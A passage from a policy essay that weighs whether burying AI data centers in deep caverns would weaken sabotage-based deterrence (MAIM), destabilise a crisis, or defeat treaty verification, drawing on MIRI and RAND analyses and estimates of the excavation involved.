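Heat is a real obstacle to burying a gigawatt data center, but size is less of one, because the caverns would need about as much digging as one underground oil store in Singapore. Missiles could still stop a buried campus by wrecking its cooling plant, but the chips and the saved training run would survive, and work could resume after repairs. Lost time is a stronger objection. A developer with a lead of a few months can't spend two years waiting for a cavern, though a rich state could keep training above ground while it digs.

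*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a rival, even against ordinary data centers. The threat of delay seems too weak to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. Burial strengthens this objection because even the most destructive conventional attack would then only delay the rival.

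In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list hardened underground data centers as one reason an attack might fail. They also describe a strategy in which the United States rejects MAIM, hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear agreements about what would trigger sabotage.

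A commenter defending MAIM replied below their article that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data center while its rival is still building it. Excavation would produce about 66,000 truckloads of rock in the low case and 530,000 in the high case, at 20 tonnes each, and satellite images would probably show the heaps years before the first chip arrived. But bombing an unfinished tunnel would destroy little of value, and it would mean starting a war over something that might happen years later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the nuclear weapons of China and the United States as one reason to doubt that either would strike the other's data centers.

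### Does hardening calm a crisis or worsen it?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that vulnerability is the danger. He says the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on each side's inability to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the basis of the system. Each side would watch the other's laboratories for an ill-defined moment of danger, and a misreading could start a war. He wants the United States to harden, hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed, and he wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

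In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. They put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race.

The Cold War comparison is imperfect because a missile submarine, which can survive an attack and retaliate, doesn't become more powerful while it waits, whereas a buried AI cluster would keep developing the capabilities that a rival fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that fear of a decisive American advantage could tempt adversaries into preventive conflict, and burying the cluster would not remove that fear.

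Much therefore depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side wins. If so, a failed strike gains nothing, and hardening makes both sides calmer. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI systems doing AI research on their own could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. A rival who believes this and sees the caverns nearing completion has a reason to attack before they are finished.

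Hardening also rules out the milder ways to stop a rival's AI project before the more violent ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Conventional missiles couldn't destroy chips under 100 meters of rock, so the only remaining threat to them would be nuclear. A state could take the less drastic step of attacking the exposed cooling plant, which would interrupt the computing without destroying the chips, but this would still be an open attack on another country's soil.

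Hendrycks and Khoja regard hardening as a sign of hostile intent when a state also refuses transparency and negotiation. Since the strikes of 2026, states have also had an ordinary reason to harden data centers, which is to defend them against drones. Two meters of soil over a data hall serves that purpose, and an American or Chinese missile could still destroy the hall. Defense against drones doesn't explain putting a hall under 100 meters of granite. Rivals that wanted to preserve MAIM could accept the soil and object only to the granite, although Iran's neighbors might want more cover than that rule would allow.

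### Enforcing an agreement against a buried cluster

Any treaty that limits AI development would face the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed in 2023 that the members of such a treaty be willing to bomb a data center that broke it. They could promise to cut off power and cooling to a data center in a deep cavern, but not to destroy it.

They would also have to find it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a cheating state would be more likely to use underground or disguised industrial sites than the seabed. Its test case is a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need about 140 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Scaled down to that size, the earlier estimates imply digging out between 70,000 and 560,000 cubic meters of rock. A quarry that sells a million tonnes of limestone a year digs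 out nearly 400,000 cubic meters, so the excavation could pass as a year or two of normal mining. The 140 megawatts of heat would be harder to explain, unless the mine stood next to a smelter or a power station.

MIRI suggests setting limits earlier, on the factories that make advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of chips in one place. Burying data centers would undermine the factory limits less, because inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory know how many are missing, even if they can't tell where the chips are buried.
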